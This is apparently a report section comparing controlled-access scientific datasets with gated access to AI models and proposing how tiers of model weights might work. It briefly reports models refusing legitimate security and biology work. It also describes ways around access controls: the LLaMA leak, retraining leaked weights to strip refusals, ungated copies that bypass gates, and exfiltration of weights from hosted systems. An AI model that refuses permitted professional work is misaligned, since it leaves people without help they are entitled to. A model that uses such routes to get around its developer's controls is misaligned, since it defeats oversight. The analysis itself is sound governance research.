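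### What researchers use instead

Someone who gives up on a controlled dataset may still do the research with other data. Waithira and colleagues' interviewees relied mainly on observational studies and household health surveys, including some run by UNICEF. Economists told Nagaraj and Tranchero that other countries' administrative records often had the same advantages as American ones and were easier to get. Economists with a local census centre also seemed to use more administrative data from other sources, so some may have become interested in such data through the centre and then chosen an easier source.

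A good substitute reduces the harm of a slow procedure. If a researcher can answer the same question with open data, the main loss is the time spent finding it. But researchers cannot use a household survey to tell whether a drug worked in a trial, and they can learn little about American workers from foreign tax records. Waithira and colleagues warn that relying on a few familiar, accessible datasets can bias the evidence and leave out already understudied groups.

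Researchers can also substitute one restricted database for another. *Differences Between Government, Consortium, and Private Database Stewards* (2026) surveyed 294 genetic researchers at American universities and found that they generally had a choice of databases. Access and the features of a database influenced their choice more than limits on what they could publish did. They had recently been moving from private databases, which generally imposed the most restrictions, towards government and consortium ones.

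A procedure that drives some researchers to use open data instead may therefore still attract others who find private companies harder to deal with. The respondents' main difficulty with government data was that the data were not comprehensive enough, so adding missing data might attract more of these researchers than shortening the form would.

### Unused datasets and popular controlled ones

Many datasets go unused for reasons unrelated to access. AlRyalat and colleagues found no publications from 115 of BioLINCC's 194 datasets (59%), although the other 79 had led to 1,086 papers by July 2019. They call the data open access, but researchers have to request the datasets, so this is evidence about a repository with some access control.

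In this repository, one study of heart disease led to 162 papers and the original Framingham Heart Study group led to 94, while most datasets led to none. This suggests the request procedure was not the main obstacle, because it would have kept use low for every dataset. Researchers were evidently willing to request data they considered valuable. The procedure may still have reduced the use of every dataset. The heart disease study, for example, might have led to 250 papers if anyone could have downloaded it.

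The figures probably overstate how much outsiders used the data. AlRyalat and colleagues acknowledge that the counts appear to include papers by the original investigators, who would have had the data anyway. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, a main site for at least one of the studies, contributed to 24% of the indexed papers.

Some controlled data are heavily used, including data from the A4 and LEARN Alzheimer's studies. The National Cancer Institute's Genomic Data Commons, which offers both open and controlled data, had more than 50,000 users a month in 2021, about as many people as belong to the American Association for Cancer Research. Grossman does not say how many of them used the controlled data, but attributes the platform's popularity largely to its staff's work cleaning the data and putting them into a common form. For a poorly documented dataset, such work could attract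 more users than removing the access committee would.

Controlled access can also increase the amount of data available. Some participants have not agreed to open release, so without controlled access, outsiders would often have no access to their data. Joly and colleagues argue that a well-designed procedure could encourage researchers to share more data, and share it sooner, in fields where open sharing is still new. If controls doubled the number of shared datasets and halved the use of each one, total use would stay the same.

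## Gated access to AI models so far

AI developers already run access regimes, and the strictest cover "hosted" models, which never leave the developer's computers. People use these models through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer can log the requests, block some of them and close accounts. People who receive a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer learns as little about what they do with it as NIH learns about what researchers do with downloaded genome files.

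### The LLaMA release and leak

In February 2023 Meta tried to give the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models, only to approved researchers. The largest model had 65 billion weights. People at universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply through a form, and Meta decided case by case. The licence allowed only non-commercial research.

About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them through a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not retrieve the files. The leaker's identity never became public. Meta may have approved someone who meant to leak the weights, or an approved researcher may have shared them carelessly.

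In July 2023, Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA, over twice as many as NIH's genomic committees received in fiscal year 2023. It did not say how many it had approved. Reviewing each request for ten minutes would have taken about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for nine people.

Meta dropped the research requirement with the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023. Companies could use it commercially, although those with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. Users still had to fill in a form and accept rules on use. Such rules are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

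### Gated repositories on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. By default, anyone can download a model there. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a model's author can "gate" it so that each user has to request access.

Gating often involves no review. By default, Hugging Face grants access to a gated model as soon as the user shares some personal information, which is registration rather than controlled access. An author who chooses manual approval decides on each request and can ask about the applicant's affiliation or plans. The author also decides what to verify, if anything.

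According to Hugging Face, a rejected user cannot request access to the same model again. A model's authors can also withdraw access later, which blocks further downloads but does not delete copies the user already has.

Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* tells users to expect approval for Llama 2 within one working day, but some users waited longer for later models. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a forum user complained that requests for several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models had gone unanswered. Another user reported, in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, that a request for one model had failed on Hugging Face but succeeded on Meta's own website. Since the same person got different answers about the same model, at least one decision probably depended on something other than the applicant's trustworthiness.

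Meta has also refused some requests for SAM 3.1, a model that picks out objects in images. An independent researcher, landrock0720, asked Meta to reopen a request to use it for labelling pictures of industrial materials (*Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*). A robotics researcher at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, hallowheart, asked whether Meta needed more information (*Request for reconsideration of gated model access*). The United States has restricted exports to that institute since 2020, which may explain the refusal. The co-founder of a small Australian company, chris16482, was still waiting for an answer (*Access request review for SAM 3.1 gated repository*).

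People who get access quickly have little reason to post about it, so these complaints do not show how common refusals or delays are. Model authors can see complete lists of the users they have accepted and rejected, so Meta could calculate an approval rate for each model.

Llama's gate is also easy to avoid. A reply to the user with pending requests suggested downloading an ungated copy from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for retraining models. Meta's licence allows people to redistribute the weights, so such copies can be legitimate. Manual approval therefore delays only users who don't know about the copies.

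### Proposals for stricter tiers

Several proposals would make weights harder to access as models become more capable. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release weights only as widely as a risk assessment supports. One of their options would limit downloads to credentialed researchers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work, in which regulators, rather than developers, would decide who may download or use the models. It accepts that some misuse would continue, but argues that publishing the most capable weights leaves no way to control a model after release.

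The most detailed proposal covers AI tools trained on biological data, some of which could help someone design a more dangerous virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains why access matters so much for these tools. They have no notion of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, propose four levels of risk:

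| Risk level | Example | Who could download the full model | Who could use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model of protein or genome sequences, not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
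| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

An applicant would count as an identifiable, legitimate user after passing an automated check of an email address or phone number and showing a link to a relevant institution or group. An applicant who must also give a reason would call the reviewer or show government identification, and would provide evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the reviewer would check funding documents or institutional support, or contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans. Contacting a colleague could expose a false project description, which NIH's committees have no routine way to detect. But the framework leaves these checks optional,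 and a reviewer might accept a grant letter alone.

At levels 3 and 4, the licence would forbid users to pass the model on. Carter and Butchello suggest requiring a signature instead of a click, or letting users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents downloads. The protected system would give researchers more freedom than an ordinary API while keeping the weights with their owner.

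Some companies already offer different levels of access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein structure model AlphaFold 3 online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and openly releases only a smaller version, for academic research. These companies also have commercial reasons for their rules, so we can't tell from the rules how much misuse risk each company sees in its model.

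Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected problems familiar to holders of genomic data. Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions, particularly over researchers in poorer countries. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to judge the evidence. Another said some scientists might not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for intimidation or funding cuts. A small laboratory could struggle to maintain even the simple level 2 checks when staff leave, and levels 3 and 4 would need continuing support.

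These are still mostly plans. The month after NTI published the framework, Jaime Yassif wrote that the organisation would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is developing managed access for its planned biological AI system, but technical work on the system has only just begun. Neither project has an approval rate or a measured waiting time yet.

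### Verified access for cybersecurity

Developers restrict what hosted models will do in cybersecurity because the skills that help defenders find software flaws also help attackers exploit them. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations using its API. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew that the checks verified the organisation but not each user (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts*, 2025).

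OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, relaxing some safeguards for verified defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April the company was putting less emphasis on restricting models and more on verifying who used them. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, while Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three.

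| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defence, such as malware analysis and fixing flaws | None given |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit development | None given |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defence, including checking reported flaws | Two days |
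| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Two weeks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

OpenAI says individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid account and sign in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that they also go through a government ID check and "know your customer" checks like those banks use. The security key makes it harder for someone else to take over an approved account with a stolen password, but it would not stop an approved user from deliberately sharing access.

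Anthropic asks individuals for photo identification and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs an industry accreditation or similar proof. A smaller firm can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers, publishes information about its services and provides evidence of recent work. Organisations seeking this tier must also attest that they carry out background checks.

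Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. This tests an applicant's claims more strictly than matching a research use statement to consent terms, but like NIH's identity checks, it reveals little about the applicant's intentions.

Both companies therefore also monitor users after approval. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, and by default people review activity that its software flags. Organisations already exempt from data retention can stay exempt for internal use. OpenAI says it monitors Daybreak users, and approval does not entitle them to have their data deleted immediately. Both companies can suspend access without waiting for users to report their own misuse, whereas NIH often relies on such reports. However, monitoring can miss misuse that looks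 like ordinary security testing.

Approval for a lower tier may give users little help with the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported a test using requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login system. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. A specialised model available only through Daybreak Red completed 95.0%. Blue can still help with routine defensive work by removing filters that block it. But security researchers had complained of persistent refusals even from the previous specialised model, which completed 57.3%.

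### Verified access for biology

Vetted access to biology capabilities has been slower to develop. *BioTIER* (July 2026), which introduced a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, noted that nobody had systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity. It recommended giving verified scientists under institutional oversight access to some of the material that models should refuse other users.

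OpenAI now has a biology programme for organisations that covers its mainline models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation must name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours, the same deadline NIH sets for breaches. False information in the application breaches the contract. Organisations that need GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, apply separately.

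OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, so an independent biologist cannot qualify, however good the project. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two versions of one model, Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants when it released the two versions, but Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations. Other biologists and chemists have to use Anthropic's Opus models for professional work because Fable blocks their questions, according to Anthropic's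 *Expanding support for scientists*. They lose some capability but can keep working while they wait for access, whereas a researcher who needs a particular genomic dataset cannot.

### Refusals, delays and missing counts

Companies may refuse applicants for reasons unrelated to their honesty. In an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic listed factors such as the applicant's main business, the security of its systems and the risk that a government could compel the applicant to provide access. Anthropic also said it would be more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

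OpenAI tells unsuccessful applicants less about its decisions. According to its troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI once removed access from some approved individuals after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

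Anthropic's earlier page set a single target of seven business days for a decision or a request for more information. The newer targets are shorter for Defense Access and longer for Red Team Access, where high demand has pushed reviews past two weeks. Specialized Access takes longer still because Anthropic and the US government review each organisation together. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a user reported that Anthropic approved them a few days after they applied, before the three tiers existed, but one case does not show whether Anthropic usually meets its targets.

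OpenAI has described the size of its cybersecurity programme only in round numbers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a goal of expanding to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, so the figures don't count approved users. Neither that announcement, the one in August, nor Anthropic's programme page gives the number of applications or refusals. The biology announcements mention first participants without saying how many there were.

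These programmes could therefore be refusing 1% of applicants or 50%. Any approval rate they published would raise the same question about resubmissions as NIH's, since Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. The programmes would also need to report each tier separately, because an applicant for Red Team Access who qualifies only for Defense Access gets that lower tier while the review continues. A single combined rate could count that person as approved even if Anthropic later refused them Red Team Access.

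## What the record predicts for tiers of model weights

No developer has published an approval rate or a measured wait for a weight tier, so the record of controlled-access data is the best guide to how one would work. Such a tier might let researchers download a powerful model's weights only after they had proved their identity, named an institution that would vouch for them and described a project. Carter and Butchello propose something similar for the riskiest biological tools, and Özcan and colleagues suggest it for frontier models that exceed safety thresholds but are useful to science. The record supports six predictions about this kind of tier, some more firmly than others.

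### Who will get the weights

Most eligible applicants will get the weights, probably between two-thirds and 95% of them. NIH's committees approved 78% of requests in 2023, US statistical agencies approved 76%, and the National Cancer Institute approved about 90% for its two screening trials. These reviewers used different criteria, but most of their applicants were probably researchers with ordinary plans. The prediction assumes that most people who apply for weights will be too.

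The approval rate for a tier of model weights will depend on who can apply. dbGaP requires applicants to have a senior post and an account in NIH's grants system, which keeps most curious people away from its committees. Meta received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA. If nine out of ten applicants to a weight tier had no relevant work, the developer could approve every serious researcher and still have an approval rate of 10%. The rate is therefore only comparable with NIH's if it leaves out applicants who don't meet the basic conditions.

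Developers are companies, and drug companies have been among the strictest holders of data. They approved only 39% of requests for data from trials they had not listed on one platform. A developer might similarly refuse critics or people who work for a competitor. Google DeepMind already restricts access to the weights of *AlphaFold 3*, and its request form limits them to non-commercial use and leaves every decision to "Google's sole discretion". An approval rate below 50% among eligible applicants would refute the prediction, unless the developer had decided in advance to release only a few copies.

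Most refusals will be for incomplete applications or projects that do not fit the tier. NIH commonly rejects applications for reasons like these, and the National Cancer Institute mostly refused projects that its data could not support. With weights, the projects that do not fit would usually be those that do not need the weights. At their highest risk level, Carter and Butchello would require a specific project that needs the model, so a reviewer might turn away someone who could do the same work through an API.

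This prediction assumes that the application asks for enough detail for applicants to make mistakes, which existing gates often do not. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of discussions on Hugging Face, quotes a rejected user who had been asked only for a name and affiliation. The user suspected that the problem was either the name or the words "independent researcher". When a form is that short, most refusals would have to be about who or where the applicant is. A developer could test the prediction by publishing the reason for each refusal. The prediction would be wrong if more than half of the refusals were for suspected deception, likely misuse or a banned location.

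### Where the time will go

Successful applicants will spend most of their wait dealing with their own institutions and meeting security requirements. In 2011, one of NIH's early committees took a median of eight days to approve a request. Researchers surveyed at about that time typically needed around three months for the whole process.

Security rules have since made the early stages longer. In mid-December 2024, less than six weeks before the deadline for NIH's new security standard, COGR (2024), an association of research institutions, warned that the standard would have a major impact and did not expect NIH to extend the deadline. The University of California, San Diego says that its office that signs requests cannot approve one until the applicant's computers comply. A researcher there could wait months before NIH receives the request. Weights that could help someone attack computer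 systems or design a virus would probably need at least as much protection as NIH data.

The prediction applies only if the developer requires an institution to sign an agreement and secure its computers. Approval can be quick without those conditions. Google DeepMind aims to answer requests for AlphaFold 3 within two to three business days, and one user quoted by Liu and colleagues complained after waiting three days for permission that normally came within two hours.

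The prediction could also be wrong if applications wait in a long queue at the developer. High demand has already slowed Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access. Developers could test the prediction by recording when each stage starts and ends. If their own review took more than half of the typical successful applicant's total wait, institutions would not be the main cause of delay.

### Who will drop out, and what they will use instead

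Small institutions and people without an institution will drop out first, because the fixed cost of security is a greater burden for them and legitimacy checks tend to favour established institutions. Those who never apply will not be counted in refusal figures.

Even light access requirements cause complaints. Liu and colleagues found that getting permission was the most common topic in discussions of general language models, appearing in 69 of the 331 threads they sampled. Most of these threads were about Llama, which accounted for a third of the models in that group. Like other online complaints, these threads do not show how many users had trouble or gave up.

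*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) treats the exclusion of people without an institution as less of a concern. It argues that they have little reason to work alone with tools that can design pandemic viruses, since most biological designs have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory. An institution could also sponsor an independent researcher and take responsibility for them.

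This is a reasonable answer for high-risk biology, but it is less convincing for cybersecurity or research on AI models, because people can do that work without a laboratory. Sponsorship also helps only those who know someone willing to sponsor them.

The prediction assumes that compliance costs small institutions as much as large ones. A cheap shared system could change that. A developer could test the prediction by comparing the users of a gated model with those of a similar ungated one. The prediction would be wrong if small institutions and independent researchers made up the same share of both groups.

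Many of those who drop out will use an ungated model if one is good enough. Protein scientists already have this choice, because Google DeepMind makes them request AlphaFold 3's weights, while the Hugging Face page *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* offers seven similar models under permissive licences. One of them, Boltz-2, is slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3, particularly at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, according to EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute. Antibody designers therefore have a good reason to request AlphaFold 3, but many other scientists can do without it.

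*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. About 3.6% of downloads in 2025 were of gated models, and two-thirds of those were of models that only required users to accept conditions. Three organisations that mainly repackage other developers' models, for example by compressing them to run on smaller computers, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. One repackaged version of Llama 3.2 was among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025.

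Most models on the site never had a gate, so the 3.6% does not measure how many people gating drives away or confirm Grossman's rule that each barrier cuts use tenfold. But the popularity of repackaged models suggests that many users are willing to get a model from someone other than its developer. The prediction about substitutes would be wrong if developers gated a popular model and downloads of its closest ungated rivals did not rise.

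People who want to misuse a model can also switch to an ungated one. A weight tier therefore denies them only the capabilities that ungated models lack, and only until ungated models catch up.

### Patient deceivers

Someone with a real post, a plausible project and enough patience will usually get the weights. Bryan Pesta obtained children's genetic data this way, and GAO's investigators got a fictitious medical study past one of three ethics boards. But such cases are few, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed, so the evidence for this prediction is weaker than that on approval rates.

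The prediction assumes that reviewers rely mainly on what the applicant and a signing official tell them. According to Carter and Butchello, companies that make DNA to order often request more when a customer wants a sequence resembling part of a pathogen, including documents showing that the institution is legitimate and an approval signed by its biosafety officer. A dishonest customer would then also have to fool or recruit that officer, who might know what the laboratory really does. Carter and Butchello's own proposal would require less than this, even at the highest risk level.

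Real employees of real institutions could test the prediction by submitting both honest and deceptive applications. If reviewers refused most of the deceptive ones and few of the honest ones, the prediction would be wrong.

### How weights differ from genomes

A data access committee compares the proposed research with the terms of participants' consent. Weights have no such terms, so the software that matches genomic requests to consent codes would be of little help. A developer has to decide for itself which uses to permit, and it can change the list at any time. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review, reproducing results and further development as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. Almost any researcher could give one of these reasons, so reviewers might approve nearly everyone. If reviewers instead tried to judge motives, they might refuse far more people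 than NIH does, with more room for bias.

A leak of model weights would also have different consequences from a leak of genomic data. Leaked genomic data can expose the people who took part in a study, but most strangers have little use for a copy. Leaked weights give the model's abilities to anyone with the hardware and skill to run it, including people the developer refused. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that people with a copy can remove the model's safeguards, compress it to run more cheaply, connect it to other tools and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. The danger is smaller for very large models, because fewer people can afford to run them.

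Weights may also attract more determined thieves than NIH data does. Most known misuse of NIH data was by researchers who exceeded their permission. A model that could find serious flaws in software would interest criminals and intelligence agencies, who could bribe an approved user or break into a laboratory's computers instead of applying. NIH's incident rate is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed.

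Weights are easier to protect than genomes in one respect, because they may not need to stay secret for as long. Keeping a model's weights secret for a year could prevent much of the harm, since the model may lose its advantage once ungated models catch up. The same delay would only postpone the harm from releasing a genome, which can identify someone for life.

For some biological models, controlling the weights alone would achieve little. Carter and Butchello note that someone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. If training takes little computing power, the developer has to control the data as well. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping the most hazardous data in secure research environments, where qualified scientists could train models on it under continuous monitoring.

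### The chance of a leak among 1,000 holders

Even a small risk per person adds up when many people hold a copy of the weights. If each of *n* holders independently has a chance *p* of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. NIH recorded 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests, or 0.09%. If each of 1,000 holders carried that risk, the chance of at least one incident would be about 59%. If the risk per holder were 0.01%, the chance would be about 10%.

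| Chance per holder | 100 holders | 1,000 holders | 10,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 9% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

These figures illustrate how risk grows with the number of holders, but they are not forecasts, because few of the 38 violations were leaks. NIH's case summaries describe only three cases in which approved users passed data to people without approval. One user put files on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded them. Another posted information about participants on a public website, and the third gave data to a journal's editorial staff. Three leaks among 42,292 approvals is a rate of 0.007%, at which 1,000 holders would have a 7% chance of at least one leak. In two other cases, human DNA sequences ended up in an open database because of mistakes in submitting or filtering the data. Counting those raises the chance to 11%.

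The risk per holder could be higher than this, since NIH counted approvals and one investigator can have several. In NIH's early totals, investigators averaged between five and six approvals each. At that ratio, the three leaks by users equal a rate of about 0.04% per investigator, and the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 investigators is about a third. NIH probably also missed some leaks, and the incentive to leak or steal weights may be greater than it is for NIH's data.

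The result also depends on the assumption that leaks are independent. If many holders used the same flawed software, for example, their leaks would tend to happen together. For the same average risk per holder, the chance of at least one leak would then be lower, but more copies might escape at once. The extra copies would make little difference with weights, because one leaked copy is enough.

A developer can also use the formula to decide how many copies to release. To keep the chance of any leak below 5%, it could approve about 500 holders if each had a 0.01% risk of leaking, but only about 56 if each had a 0.09% risk.

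### What a weight tier could still achieve

A restricted tier can still be useful if the weights eventually leak, as long as the leak doesn't come too soon. If a developer gives 500 companies the weights of a model that finds software flaws, and the weights leak three months later, the companies have had three months to repair their products before attackers get the same model. If the weights leak within about a week, as LLaMA's did, the delay helps much less.

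A tier may also deter some people from leaking. Approved holders have given their names and employers, so they risk their jobs and reputations if the developer can trace a leak to them. A list of holders may not be enough to identify the leaker, since any of them could be responsible. The developer could make each copy slightly different to help trace leaks, although a skilled leaker might be able to remove the differences.

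A list of approved users would be useful after an honest mistake. When 77 people's data were submitted by mistake, NIH contacted the 64 approved users who had downloaded the dataset and confirmed that they had destroyed their copies. It did the same with 49 users after receiving data from someone who had withdrawn from a study. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability in a model after releasing it could contact every approved holder, which would be impossible if anyone had been able to download the weights. The developer would still depend on the holders' cooperation, which UK Biobank has not had from hundreds of institutions.

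Agreements also give the developer grounds to punish misuse. In *A message to our participants*, UK Biobank justified its suspensions over the sale listings by citing a clear breach of contract. Suspending someone who already has the weights does not stop them from using the model, but it can stop them from getting the next one. That could be a serious penalty where models quickly become outdated.

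Whether these benefits justify a tier depends on the alternative, and a tier is easiest to defend when the developer would otherwise release nothing. A tier gives researchers more freedom than keeping the weights on the developer's computers does, but it creates more opportunities for a leak. Compared with releasing the weights to everyone, it adds delay and accountability but excludes some honest researchers.

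### Which designs fit the evidence

If institutions cause most of the delay, vetting people once should save more time than speeding up the developer's review. Feldman and colleagues propose that research institutions vouch for their own staff through a one-time request, after which most researchers could work without interruption. The developer would keep a list of trusted institutions and could drop any that repeatedly vouched for people who broke the rules.

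One-time vetting is riskier for downloads than for hosted models, because the developer cannot take back a file if an approved researcher's plans change. If the same approval covered every model in a tier, one dishonest person or stolen account could also expose all of them. A developer could reduce that risk by vetting the person once but still requiring a short request for each set of weights.

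Strong identity checks could have stopped the false affiliation in 2024, but not Pesta, who used his real name, or the two people at Chinese hospitals who, according to UK Biobank (2026), used colleagues' logins.

Feldman and colleagues also want developers to share lists of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse. Such a list could have prevented Pesta's second approval only if it included people still under investigation. Including them could shut an innocent researcher out of every major model, so listed researchers would need a quick way to appeal.

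Audits after approval can catch changes of plan and careless security. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank listings to argue that oversight should continue after access begins. UK Biobank is moving in this direction. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reports in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that it will reopen in stages, vet researchers and institutions more fully and look more actively for violations.

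An auditor who visits a laboratory can check who has access to the weights and whether the computers are secure, but cannot prove that nobody has a second copy at home.

Hosting the model gives the developer much more to audit, just as hosting data does for NIH's All of Us programme. For biological models, Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing users' outputs with their stated research. A vaccine researcher who generated sequences resembling influenza proteins could continue after a brief review. The same sequences would be more suspicious from someone who had applied to study mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

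Hosting can offer more than a chat window. Carter and Butchello point out that some APIs let users retrain a model on their own data without seeing its weights. Researchers who need to examine the weights could do so on a protected system, provided that the system checks what leaves it. UK Biobank's platform failed to do this.

Weights may be easier to guard there than health records, because the file is so large. The biggest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. If each user could export one gigabyte a day, one user would need more than four months to copy the file, giving the developer time to notice. The developer would still need to inspect exports, because users could copy the file faster by compressing it or working together.

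The main drawbacks of hosting are cost and trust. Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected platforms to be expensive to set up and maintain, and thought some foreign scientists might find it difficult to use one run by the US government. Researchers may also not want a developer to watch them study its model's faults. An independent host could ease that concern, and public funding could keep the service affordable for the small institutions that would otherwise drop out first.

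A developer that could not accept a single leak should host the model instead of releasing its weights, because no review in the record is reliable enough to make 1,000 downloaded copies safe. For less dangerous models, a download tier with strong identity checks, one-time vetting and random audits would probably give most of the available protection. Detailed project review would add the most delay for the least benefit, unless reviewers also checked the plans with someone other than the applicant.
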